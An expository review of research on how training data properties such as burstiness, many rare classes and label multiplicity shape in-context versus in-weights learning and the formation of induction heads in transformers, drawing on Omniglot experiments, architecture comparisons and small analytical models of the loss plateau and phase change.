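# How training data make in-context learning and induction heads emerge, fail to form, or fade

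## Learning from the context and learning in the weights

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained neural network to use patterns or examples in its current input without any change to the network. For example, a language model that reads a list of invented words and their meanings can often give the right meaning when one of the words appears again, even though that word was never in its training texts. Much of the model's other output comes from its weights, the network's adjustable numbers, where training has stored associations such as a country and its capital. Researchers call this kind of learning in-weights learning (IWL).

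The transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, can learn both from the context and in the weights, and its training data strongly affect which one it comes to rely on. Researchers study this effect by training many networks on data that differ in one property, such as how often an item recurs within a passage, and recording which kind of learning appears, when, and whether it lasts. Some also track the induction circuit, a small part of the network that lets it continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

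### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a training text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, averaged over many positions. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens. This procedure has no explicit objective for in-context learning.

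Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At first, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Later layers can read what earlier layers wrote, and the vector has enough dimensions to hold several pieces of information at once. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

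Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position *i*, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and so obtains the attention weights

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)},$$

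which are positive and sum to one. The head then takes the average of the values, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$, and adds a linear transformation of it to the residual stream at position *i*. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values determine what moves. Most transformers also have layers called MLPs, which process each position separately. Many of the small models in this research leave them out, because attention alone is easier to analyse.

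### Two routes to one answer

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Alan" as an example. Suppose a passage on the history of computing has already mentioned Alan Turing, and the model has to predict what follows a second "Alan". It can predict "Turing" through in-weights learning, because that surname followed "Alan" in many training texts, or through in-context learning, because "Turing" followed "Alan" a few lines earlier.

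In other passages, the context and the weights point to different names, or only one of them helps. In a text about the number theorist Alan Baker, the stored association still points to "Turing", but the context points to "Baker". If the first name did not appear in the training data, only the context can help. At the first "Alan" in any passage, the model has nothing earlier to copy, so it must rely on its weights.

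In-context learning and in-weights learning also differ in speed. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes in-weights learning as slow because it needs many examples and many small weight updates. In-context learning can work from a handful of examples, or from one.

"In-context learning" has two meanings in this literature, and they are measured differently. In the few-shot sense, an experimenter puts several solved examples of a task in the input and checks whether the model solves the next one. The broader sense covers any improvement in prediction as the text goes on, usually measured as the difference in loss between an early and a late position.

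### The induction circuit

If a sequence contains the tokens A B and later A again, B is a sensible prediction for the next token. Elhage and colleagues analyzed small two-layer transformers without MLPs and found that two attention heads, one in each layer, together produce this prediction.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies the identity of the token there into the current position's residual stream. The residual stream at B therefore contains the identities of both the current token, B, and the previous token, A, in separate dimensions.

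The head in the second layer is the induction head. At the second A, it forms its query from the current token, A, and compares it with keys formed from the previous-token head's output. The query matches the key at B, so the induction head attends to B. The value at B carries B's identity. The head copies this into the residual stream at the second A, which raises the logit of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another.

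The same steps work for any A and any B. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, which a table of stored word pairs could not have achieved. The pair of heads is sufficient for the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

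*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second design, Q-composition, alongside the first. The early head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The later head uses this position in its query to attend to the next token, which is again B. This design requires position information in the residual stream, and some architectures do not put it there.

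### Why one layer is normally not enough

An attention weight depends only on the information at the two positions when the head compares them. In the first layer, the position of B contains B and perhaps its place in the text, but nothing about the token before it. A first-layer head at the second A therefore cannot use the fact that A preceded B to find B. One-layer models copy in a cruder way. A head attends from the current token to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, according to statistics in the weights, and raises their probability.

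Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. A one-layer transformer with *h* heads, vectors of dimension *m* and *p* bits of numerical precision can do the task only if *hmp* grows at least in proportion to the input length *n*. A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads and dimensions and a precision that grows only as log *n*.

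The proof divides a sequence between two people. The first knows *n*/2 arbitrary bits, each of which follows some token. The second knows the position of the token being looked up, and therefore which bit is the answer. In a single layer, the two people's tokens contribute separate terms to each head's output, so the first person could summarize theirs in a message of length proportional to *hmp*, and the second could then work out the network's answer. But a message that lets the second person recover any one of *n*/2 arbitrary bits must itself contain at least *n*/2 bits. A single layer can therefore do the task only if *hmp* grows at least in proportion to *n*, which makes the layer very large for long sequences.

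### The prefix-matching score

To follow induction heads through training, researchers need a number that they can compute for every head at every saved stage. The usual one is the prefix-matching score. The experimenter draws *T* random tokens, repeats the sequence once, and measures how much attention the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after its first occurrence. In the form that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use, the score is

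$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} \alpha_{i,\; i-T+1}.$$

With *T* = 50, the token at position 60 repeats the one at position 10, and the formula counts the attention from position 60 to position 11. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over all the preceding tokens would score about 0.014. The tokens are random so that word associations in the weights don't help.

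In large models, only a small minority of heads have high scores. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, score 0.3 or more, and a few reach 0.98.

The score measures only where a head attends. Some heads in larger models match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Aoyama and colleagues therefore compared the score with two other measures, the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token and the whole model's accuracy on repeated tokens. In the model they show, all three rose abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy lagged a little because it improves only once the correct token has become the most probable one.

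### The phase change of 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, applied such measurements throughout the training of 34 transformers, which had 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th.

In every model with more than one layer, this gauge rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to roughly 0.4 during a short stretch within the first 5 billion or so training tokens, then hardly changed for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability, on a geometric average, late in the text as early in it. Over the same stretch, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply and the loss curve showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues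 called this a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

Individual predictions shifted as they would if the models were copying from earlier text. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the family, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

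Coincidence in time does not establish a cause, but Olsson and colleagues also ran two interventions on small models. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each key combined information from its own position and the previous one, which normally requires a previous-token head. With this change, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In the second, they removed heads one at a time from trained models and measured the effect on in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they supplied most of it was weaker, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, which makes the effect of removing one hard to interpret.

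They had no such removals for the large models. Their case for those models rested on the shared timing, observed at only 14 or 15 saved stages per model, on examples of induction heads that also did more abstract matching, and on the resemblance to small models. They also pointed out a rival explanation, that training may produce many kinds of cooperation between heads at that moment, with induction only one of them. Researchers still dispute how far induction heads account for few-shot learning in large models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that both induction heads and a different type, function-vector heads, contribute.

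### Changing the data and testing for each strategy

Removing a head from a trained network shows what the network depends on, but not why training produced that head. To learn what the data contribute, researchers train networks from scratch on altered data while keeping the architecture and training procedure the same.

Chan and colleagues established the basic design using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training. In some sequences, the query character and one other character each appeared three times among the eight images, so the network could not succeed by simply giving the most frequent label. The experimenters could vary one property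 of the data, such as the share of these repetitive sequences, and train again. Changing one property can also change another. With the amount of training fixed, for example, adding more characters makes each of them rarer.

Accuracy on the training sequences does not show whether a network copies labels from the context or recalls them from its weights. When the query character appears in the context, it has the same label that the network could have memorised, so both strategies give the same answer. The same problem arises with text. In the model data of Musat and colleagues, a fraction $f_r$ of queries involve tokens too rare to memorise, and a fraction $f_v$ of the remaining queries have an unusual successor, like "Baker" after "Alan". Memorised associations are enough to answer the rest, which make up a share $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ of all queries. If both fractions are 10%, a network with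 no in-context learning can still be right 81% of the time.

Chan and colleagues therefore tested their networks on two further kinds of sequence, each of which only one strategy can solve.

| Sequence | Query character in the context | Label of the query | Copying from context | Recall from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive training sequence | Three times | Same as always | Correct | Correct |
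| In-context test | Four times, never seen in training | 0 or 1, assigned at random | Correct | No help |
| In-weights test | Absent | Same as in training | No help | Correct |

The in-context test has two new characters with four examples each. The experimenters compare only the network's scores for the labels 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and simply picking one of the labels in the context does no better. In the in-weights test, any training label could be the answer, so chance is usually about 1 in 1,600. Running both tests at intervals during training gives a separate curve for each kind of learning.

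They also ran the in-context test on characters from training, with the labels reassigned at random. The networks did only slightly better than on new characters. Because the memorised label conflicts with the label in the context, this test measures which of the two a network relies on more. A network that can copy from the context could still score low if it gives more weight to what it has memorised.

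## Burstiness, many rare classes and changing labels

Before large language models existed, researchers could already train networks to learn from context through meta-training. Every sequence in meta-training contains new items or newly assigned labels, so the network can find the answer only in the context. In ordinary supervised training, items recur evenly and keep the same labels, and the network gradually stores those labels in its weights.

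Language models learned from context without meta-training. Chan and colleagues suspected that this was possible because natural text has features of both supervised training and meta-training. As in supervised training, words recur and mostly keep their meanings. But most words are rare, and a rare word often appears several times in one passage after a long absence, a tendency called burstiness. Many words also change meaning between passages. Within a single passage, a rare or ambiguous word therefore resembles an item in meta-training. The Omniglot experiments started from supervised data, with one fixed label per handwritten character, and added such features one at a time.

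### Bursty and non-bursty sequences

The training data mixed two kinds of sequence. In the bursty kind, the query character and a second character each appear three times in the context. In an example from Chan and colleagues' presentation of the work, the eight labels are 821, 821, 45, 216, 579, 821, 216 and 216. If the query is another drawing of character 821, a model that simply gives the most frequent label will be right only half the time, because 216 is equally frequent.

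In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters are drawn at random from the whole collection. With 1,600 characters, the query character has about a 0.5% chance of appearing among the eight labelled images, so the network nearly always has to rely on its weights.

An image-processing network turned each drawing into a vector, and a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters processed the images and labels in order. Chan and colleagues trained the two networks together for 500,000 steps, computing the loss only on the prediction for the query. They repeated each condition three or five times.

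The two labels in the in-context test, 0 and 1, were the labels of other characters during training. If anything, this makes the test harder, because the network has to override those associations. It also means that no network had to produce a label it hadn't seen before.

When a labelled image is followed later by another image of the same character, the sequence has the form A B … A, which an induction circuit can complete with the label B. But the two drawings of A usually differ, so an attention head would have to match them by similarity. Chan and colleagues did not examine attention heads, so their results show which kind of learning a network relied on but not which circuit produced it.

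### The share of bursty sequences

As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. If no sequences are bursty, copying from the context almost never lowers the loss, so training does little to favor it. *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated this experiment with 13 architectures. All of them stayed at chance on the in-context test when trained without bursty sequences.

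The decline of in-weights learning is less obvious. The query character has its usual label in both kinds of sequence, so the network gets the same number of chances to memorise labels whatever the mixture. A likely explanation lies in the size of the weight updates. For each label *k*, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to the label, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Once a network copies well, its probabilities on bursty sequences are nearly right, the gradient is close to zero, and the weights hardly change. If 90% of sequences are bursty, only the remaining 10% still give the network much reason to memorise.

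The balance is not always permanent. Some networks relied on the context early in training and moved towards their weights later.

### More and rarer characters

Chan and colleagues then kept the share of bursty sequences at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In-context learning improved again, and in-weights learning fell. To get more characters than Omniglot contains, they rotated each character by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with and without mirroring, and treated the eight versions as separate characters. With these 12,800 characters, in-context learning improved further and in-weights learning fell further. They kept altered versions of the training characters out of the test.

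Besides changing the number of characters, this last step meant that the same picture could have several labels, because a symmetrical character, such as a circle, looks the same after rotation. Chan and colleagues point out that this may itself have favoured in-context learning.

Seeing each character less often cannot fully explain why the network memorises more slowly when there are more characters. With 16 times as many characters and the same amount of training, each character is the query one-sixteenth as often. But when Chan and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of exposures per character, the network with 1,600 characters was still much slower to reach a given level of in-weights learning.

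One possibility is that the outcome depends on which kind of learning develops first. A network can memorise 100 characters quickly, and the loss is then too low to drive it to learn copying. Memorising 1,600 characters takes longer, so copying can develop first and remove most of the reason to memorise. Another possibility is that 1,600 associations interfere with each other more than 100 do, because they share the same weights. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

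A large number of characters was not enough by itself. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning needed bursty sequences as well.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also links in-context learning on Omniglot to rarity. It describes a transformer trained on 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, with only two labelled images in each context. In-context learning appeared first on the rare characters, but it faded as the amount of training data grew.

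### Several labels for one character

In the next experiment, each character had several possible labels. Each sequence used one of these labels, chosen at random, every time the character appeared. Similarly, an ambiguous word such as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a text. The number of possible labels per character is called label multiplicity.

In-context learning became stronger as label multiplicity rose. Memorised associations are less useful here, because they can only narrow the answer down to the character's possible labels. If a character has *m* equally likely labels, the best a network can do from its weights alone is to give each of them a probability of 1/*m*. Its average loss then cannot fall below

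$$-\ln\frac{1}{m} = \ln m.$$

This is 0.69 nats for two labels and 2.3 nats for ten. On a bursty sequence, a network can bring the loss close to zero by copying the label from the context. As *m* grows, the data become more like meta-training, where a label from one sequence doesn't help the network predict labels in the next.

Chan and colleagues report only in-context learning results for this experiment. In-weights learning would be harder to define, since a character absent from the context no longer has a single correct label.

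Changing the number of characters or labels also changes the number of possible answers, but chance on the in-context test is 50% in every condition. Chan and colleagues also calculated accuracy over all possible labels and found a similar pattern, though these results are harder to compare because chance differed between conditions.

### Variation within a character

Chan and colleagues also varied how much the images of one character differed. At one extreme, every image of a character was identical. The code for the experiments, Google DeepMind's *Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, uses the first of the character's 20 drawings for this image. In the intermediate conditions, they added new random noise to the image's pixels each time it appeared. At the other extreme, they used all 20 drawings.

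More variation in how each character looked led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. This surprised Chan and colleagues, because variation makes characters harder to recognise for both kinds of learning. They concluded that variation hinders in-weights learning more.

One possible reason is that answering from a bursty context takes less work than answering from the weights. To answer from its weights, a network with 1,600 characters has to assign 32,000 drawings to the right labels. With a bursty context, it only has to compare the query with eight images, which show at most four characters. A fairly rough measure of similarity may be enough for this, and the same measure works for every character. If all images of a character are identical, the comparison is even easier, but so is memorising, and the network needs the context less.

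However, variation helps only up to a point. If the network cannot match two drawings of the same character, it cannot copy the right label. Matching was hardest with the full set of drawings, and this difficulty limited both kinds of learning.

Every character was equally common in all these experiments, and no network kept both kinds of learning at a high level. Chan and colleagues got both in one network only when they made some characters much more common than others.

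### Recurrent networks on the same data

Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks to test whether the data alone were responsible. A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary of it forward in a vector. Unlike a transformer, it cannot go back to earlier elements. They tested a plain recurrent network (RNN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control what the summary keeps.

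The data contained 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences. Each architecture, with either 2 or 12 layers, was trained with 15 combinations of learning rate and warm-up period, for a total of 90 runs including the transformers. Some transformers learned in context, but no recurrent network ever scored above chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks were no better at in-weights learning than the transformers, so a stronger tendency to memorise does not explain their failure.

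The networks were only approximately matched in size, though Chan and colleagues describe them as matched. The 12-layer LSTM had about 628,000 parameters, a quarter fewer than the transformer. With two layers, the difference was about a tenth.

Xie and colleagues (2022) had already found evidence that LSTMs can learn in context on other data. In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they trained LSTMs and transformers on artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with hidden states, and both architectures learned from examples in the context.

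Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training recurrent networks on the Omniglot task itself. They also trained convolutional networks, which combine nearby positions with learned filters, and newer alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, a state-space model that carries a summary forward as a recurrent network does but trains more efficiently. They tried several learning rates, depths and random starting points, and trained for 100,000 steps. The table gives the in-context accuracy of each architecture's best run, for eight of the architectures, with 90% bursty sequences.

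| Architecture | Type | After 30,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Transformer | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Transformer | 94% | 70% |
| Mamba | State-space | 92% | 93% |
| Hyena | State-space-inspired | 95% | 78% |
| GRU | Recurrent | 82% | 57% |
| RNN | Recurrent | 68% | 53% |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 67% | 48% |
| LightConv | Convolutional | 49% | 50% |

Llama 2 and GPT-2 here mean small networks with those designs that Lee and colleagues trained from scratch. The GRU, which Chan and colleagues had not tested, is a gated recurrent network like the LSTM. When every sequence was bursty, the best GRU was still at 87% after 70,000 steps.

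These results contradict the finding that recurrent networks cannot learn this task in context, but they do not show that recurrent networks match transformers. Each figure comes from the best of many runs of an architecture, which exaggerates accuracy somewhat. Chance probably does not explain the figures entirely, because the best runs without bursty sequences scored only between 46% and 54%. But recurrent networks failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the exceptions to lucky settings. When 90% of sequences were bursty, even those exceptions had lost most of the ability by the end of training.

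### Ability and tendency

A low score on the in-context test may only mean that the network relied on memorised labels, so Lee and colleagues also used tasks that cannot be solved by memorisation. In one, each sequence pairs symbols in a new way, and the network has to recall a given symbol's partner. All 13 architectures learned the easier versions of these tasks.

On the hardest version, with 40 symbols and 31 example pairs, the best LSTM answered 74% of queries correctly, close to the 80% of the best transformers. But across all runs the LSTM averaged only 16%, while the Llama 2 design averaged 80%. This suggests that the LSTM was capable of doing most of the task but seldom learned to do so in training.

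Networks without attention or recurrence can also learn in context. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, used a task much like the Omniglot one, but with points from clusters instead of drawings. Each cluster had a fixed label, and the query always came from the same cluster as some of the eight labelled points in the context. With 2,048 clusters and four points from each of two clusters in every context, MLPs learned to use the context. Given enough computation, their loss came close to zero, as it did for transformers. During training, their loss tended to plateau at the level they would get by splitting probability equally between the two labels in the context. In the Omniglot task, a second repeated character makes this shortcut unreliable.

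The number of clusters had the same effect as the number of characters in Omniglot. MLPs and transformers memorised the labels when there were few clusters and relied on the context when there were many, although MLPs needed somewhat more clusters to switch. The influence of many rare classes is therefore not specific to attention.

MLPs were clearly weaker at another task, in which the network has to infer a linear relation from example points and apply it to a new point. Tong and Pehlevan found that plain MLPs could no longer learn this in context with more than 26 examples, while transformers still came close to the best possible error. Mamba can also learn such relations, and *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) explains mathematically how training leads it to do so. As Mamba processes the examples one by one, its hidden state gradually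 aligns with the relation in the context.

The balance also differs between transformer architectures. When half the sequences were bursty, Lee and colleagues found a strong tendency towards in-context learning in the Llama 2 design but not in GPT-2, which needed 90% bursty sequences to learn in context consistently. They suspect the difference comes from how the two designs represent positions in the sequence.

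*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports a similar difference between transformers that all apply 12 layers. One applied the same four layers three times, one grew from four layers to 12 during training by copying layers, and an ordinary transformer had 12 separate layers from the start. When labels were fixed and every sequence was bursty, the looped and grown transformers kept more in-context learning and showed less in-weights learning than the ordinary one. When every sequence had new labels, all three reached almost 100% accuracy, but the ordinary transformer took longer.

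When a network can also memorise the answers, small transformers learn from context under a much wider range of settings than recurrent networks do. This difference reflects tendency more than ability, since the failed recurrent runs do not prove that recurrent networks are incapable of in-context learning. Attention is not necessary for in-context learning, and some newer architectures without standard attention, such as Mamba, come close to transformers or match them.

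This pattern extends to simple language. Lee and colleagues trained networks with about 33 million parameters on short stories written in a young child's vocabulary. In most architectures, the advantage in predicting late tokens over early ones increased abruptly, as Olsson and colleagues had observed in transformers. The increase was largest in transformers and Mamba. Many of these architectures have no attention heads, so they cannot contain induction heads in the usual sense. Lee and colleagues leave open what performs the same function in them.

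### Limits of the Omniglot design

The Omniglot sequences are much more regular than text. Every image has its label immediately after it, and the query always comes last. In text, the useful information may be anywhere, and the model has to identify which earlier words matter. Chan and colleagues suggested repeating the experiments with symbols instead of images and with next-token prediction. Google DeepMind's code contains a version with symbols, but the published results do not use it.

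The Omniglot experiments also differ from language modeling in their loss, which is computed only on the query. When a character repeats within the context, the network could predict its label by copying, but the loss does not train it to do so. A language model has a loss at every token, whether or not the context contains anything to copy, so each passage can encourage both kinds of learning. The Omniglot results show the direction in which a property of the data pushes a network, but not how much burstiness or how many rare words a language model needs.

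When the share of bursty sequences rises from zero to one, characters become more clustered and repeat more often within a sequence, and the share of queries that the context can answer rises from about 0.5% to 100%. These changes need not occur together in text. A word may occur ten times on a page with a different word after it each time, so copying what followed it before would give the wrong answer. Because the experiments change all three together, they cannot show which one drives in-context learning. Later work suggests that exact repetition matters more than clustering itself.

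## How an induction head forms and how the data set its timing

The Omniglot experiments showed which kind of learning a network relied on, but not how its attention heads changed. Later researchers made the task and the network small enough to follow the whole circuit through training. An induction head appears abruptly because its parts depend on one another, and different properties of the data speed up or slow down different parts.

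### A smaller version of the character task

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, replaced the handwritten characters with random vectors. Each of *K* classes has a centre $\mu_k$, and every example of the class is that centre plus fresh noise $\eta$:

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the within-class variation, and the division keeps all examples at about the same length. The classes share 32 labels. A training sequence has eight examples, each followed by its label, and then a query whose label the network must predict. In a bursty sequence, *B* of the eight examples belong to the query's class.

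The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP classifier that converts the query's final vector into label probabilities. Reddy trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of sequences, and repeated every condition from six random starting points.

Even this small network reproduced the main Omniglot results. More classes, more copies of the query's class and more variation within classes increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. But while Chan and colleagues' Omniglot networks relied on the context when 90% of sequences were bursty, Reddy's always ended up memorising unless every sequence was bursty. When only some sequences are bursty, only memorising can bring the loss to zero, because copying a label from the context fails whenever the context lacks the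 query's class.

Reddy suggests that copying and memorising develop independently, each at its own rate, until the loss is close to zero and both stop. More classes and more variation slow memorising, while more copies of the query's class speed up copying. This supports the idea that the outcome in Omniglot depended on which kind of learning developed first. The same small network learned both strategies when some training sequences had new classes and others had no example of the query's class, so that neither strategy could solve them all. The trade-off is therefore not due to a lack of capacity in the network.

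### A slow phase and then a jump

To watch copying develop, Reddy gave the network many sequences with entirely new classes, where memorising does not help. In one run, these sequences made up 80% of the data. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first, then jumped to 100%.

During the slow phase, the first layer spread its attention evenly, so the network could not match each label to its item. It did learn that the answer is always one of the labels in the context. Guessing among those eight labels instead of all 32 raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5%.

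At the jump, two attention patterns appeared together. In the first layer, each label began to attend to the item just before it, which is the pattern of a previous-token head. In the second layer, the query began to attend to the correct label, which is the pattern of an induction head. Both patterns appeared in much the same way in all six runs.

To test whether these patterns alone could produce the jump, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a hand-built version that has only two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (The letters here are those of the later theories described below.) If $c_i$ is the content of the token at position *i*, the model computes

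$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha\,[j=i-1]}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{\alpha\,[k=i-1]}},\qquad b_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,c_j,\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, b_j\cdot c_i}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{\beta\, b_k\cdot c_i}}.$$

The bracket $[j=i-1]$ equals 1 if token *j* comes just before token *i*, and 0 otherwise. The first layer's attention is $a_{ij}$, and the second layer's is $s_{ij}$. The first layer brings the content $b_i$ to position *i*, where the model stores it separately from the token's own content. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens attention to the previous token, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the match between the query and the item stored at each label. If both are zero, attention is uniform in both layers.

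With a trainable classifier on top, this model reproduced the effects of all the data properties. Reddy also tested a version with an added parameter for a general preference for attending to labels. Its accuracy jumped as it had in the full network, even when Reddy held that parameter at zero. The induction head can therefore form without the network first learning to attend to labels in general. These results strongly suggest that the induction head causes the jump in the small network, although Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms.

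### Why the loss has a plateau and a cliff

Reddy then reduced the model to a formula for the loss, which shows how each stage depends on the others. Suppose the context has *N* items with *N* different labels, out of *L* labels in total. A label attends to the item before it with weight $e^\alpha/(e^\alpha+N)$, where *N* stands for the typical number of competing tokens. The strength of the match between the query and the correct label is then

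$$y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}.$$

The query attends to the correct label with weight $e^y/(e^y+2N)$, because 2*N* other tokens compete for its attention. A third number, $\gamma$, measures how well the classifier turns a label's vector into a high score for that label. The correct label's score exceeds that of any other label in the context by $z_{\text{in}}$, and that of any label outside the context by $z_{\text{out}}$:

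$$z_{\text{in}} = \gamma\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N},\qquad z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}.$$

The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\left[1+(N-1)\,e^{-z_{\text{in}}}+(L-N)\,e^{-z_{\text{out}}}\right].$$

Training starts with all three numbers at zero, where the loss is ln *L*, or 3.47 nats for 32 labels. At this point only $\gamma$ has a nonzero gradient. Changing $\beta$ has no effect while $\gamma$ is zero, because the classifier does not use what the second layer retrieves. Changing $\alpha$ has no effect while $\beta$ is zero, because the second layer does not use what the first layer retrieves.

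So $\gamma$ grows first. It grows slowly because the query's attention is still spread over 17 tokens, and its growth lowers the scores of labels outside the context. But while *y* is zero, $z_{\text{in}}$ is zero however large $\gamma$ becomes, and the loss cannot fall below ln *N*, which is 2.08 nats for eight items. During this plateau, the network guesses among the labels in the context.

Once $\gamma$ is above zero, $\beta$ has a gradient, and once $\beta$ is above zero, so does $\alpha$. Growth in any of them now increases the effect of the others, and the exponentials amplify it further. The formula gives these values for *N* = 8, *L* = 32 and $\gamma$ = 17:

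| Match strength *y* | Attention to the correct label | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2.82 |
| 1 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.003 |

The first layer makes the drop even steeper. Without a previous-token head ($\alpha$ = 0), $\beta$ has to reach 27 for *y* to equal 3, but it only has to reach about 3.4 when $\alpha$ = 4. During gradient descent, the loss therefore barely falls for a long time and then drops very quickly, even though the weights change continuously and the data stay the same.

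The formula also predicts that learning will be difficult when every context contains all the labels. Then *L* = *N*, the last term vanishes, and not even $\gamma$ has a gradient at the start. Reddy tested this in the hand-built model with eight labels and eight items per sequence. Only two of six runs learned to copy, while the other four settled into a poor solution. The full network did not learn to copy reliably either. Learning that the answer is somewhere in the context helps the rest of the circuit form, but this partial solution lowers the loss only when contexts leave out some of the labels.

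The formula leaves out the randomness of training and the noise that attention to the items adds. The slow phase may also be shorter in language models, because many of them use the same vectors to read tokens and to score them (weight tying), which could make $\gamma$ large from the start.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Measurements of attention during training show which patterns appear together, but not which of them delays the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method called clamping. From the first training step, they fixed chosen internal computations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest.

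Each sequence contained two labelled Omniglot images and a query from one of the two classes. The labels were assigned afresh in each sequence, so the network could not memorise them. The default setting had 50 classes and five labels. A two-layer attention-only transformer first plateaued at 50% accuracy, splitting its guess between the two labels in the context. It then went through a phase change and reached 99.99%.

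A simple product illustrates why clamping is informative. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers whose product is 1, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes *a* at the rate

$$bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If an experimenter fixes *b* and *c* at 1, the rate is 0.9, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau. Singh and colleagues used a version of this example with vectors. They reasoned that if a part of the real circuit is learned smoothly once everything else is in place, it contains no smaller parts whose learning depends on one another.

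They applied clamping to a network with a single active head in the second layer:

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Phase change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar phase change |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper change, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 steps |
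| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits must develop together. The previous-token head moves information about the item to its label's position, the matching subcircuit compares the query with that stored item, and the copying subcircuit turns the retrieved label into the output. These correspond roughly to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the formula. Earlier explanations focused on the previous-token head and matching, and many researchers assumed that copying was easy.

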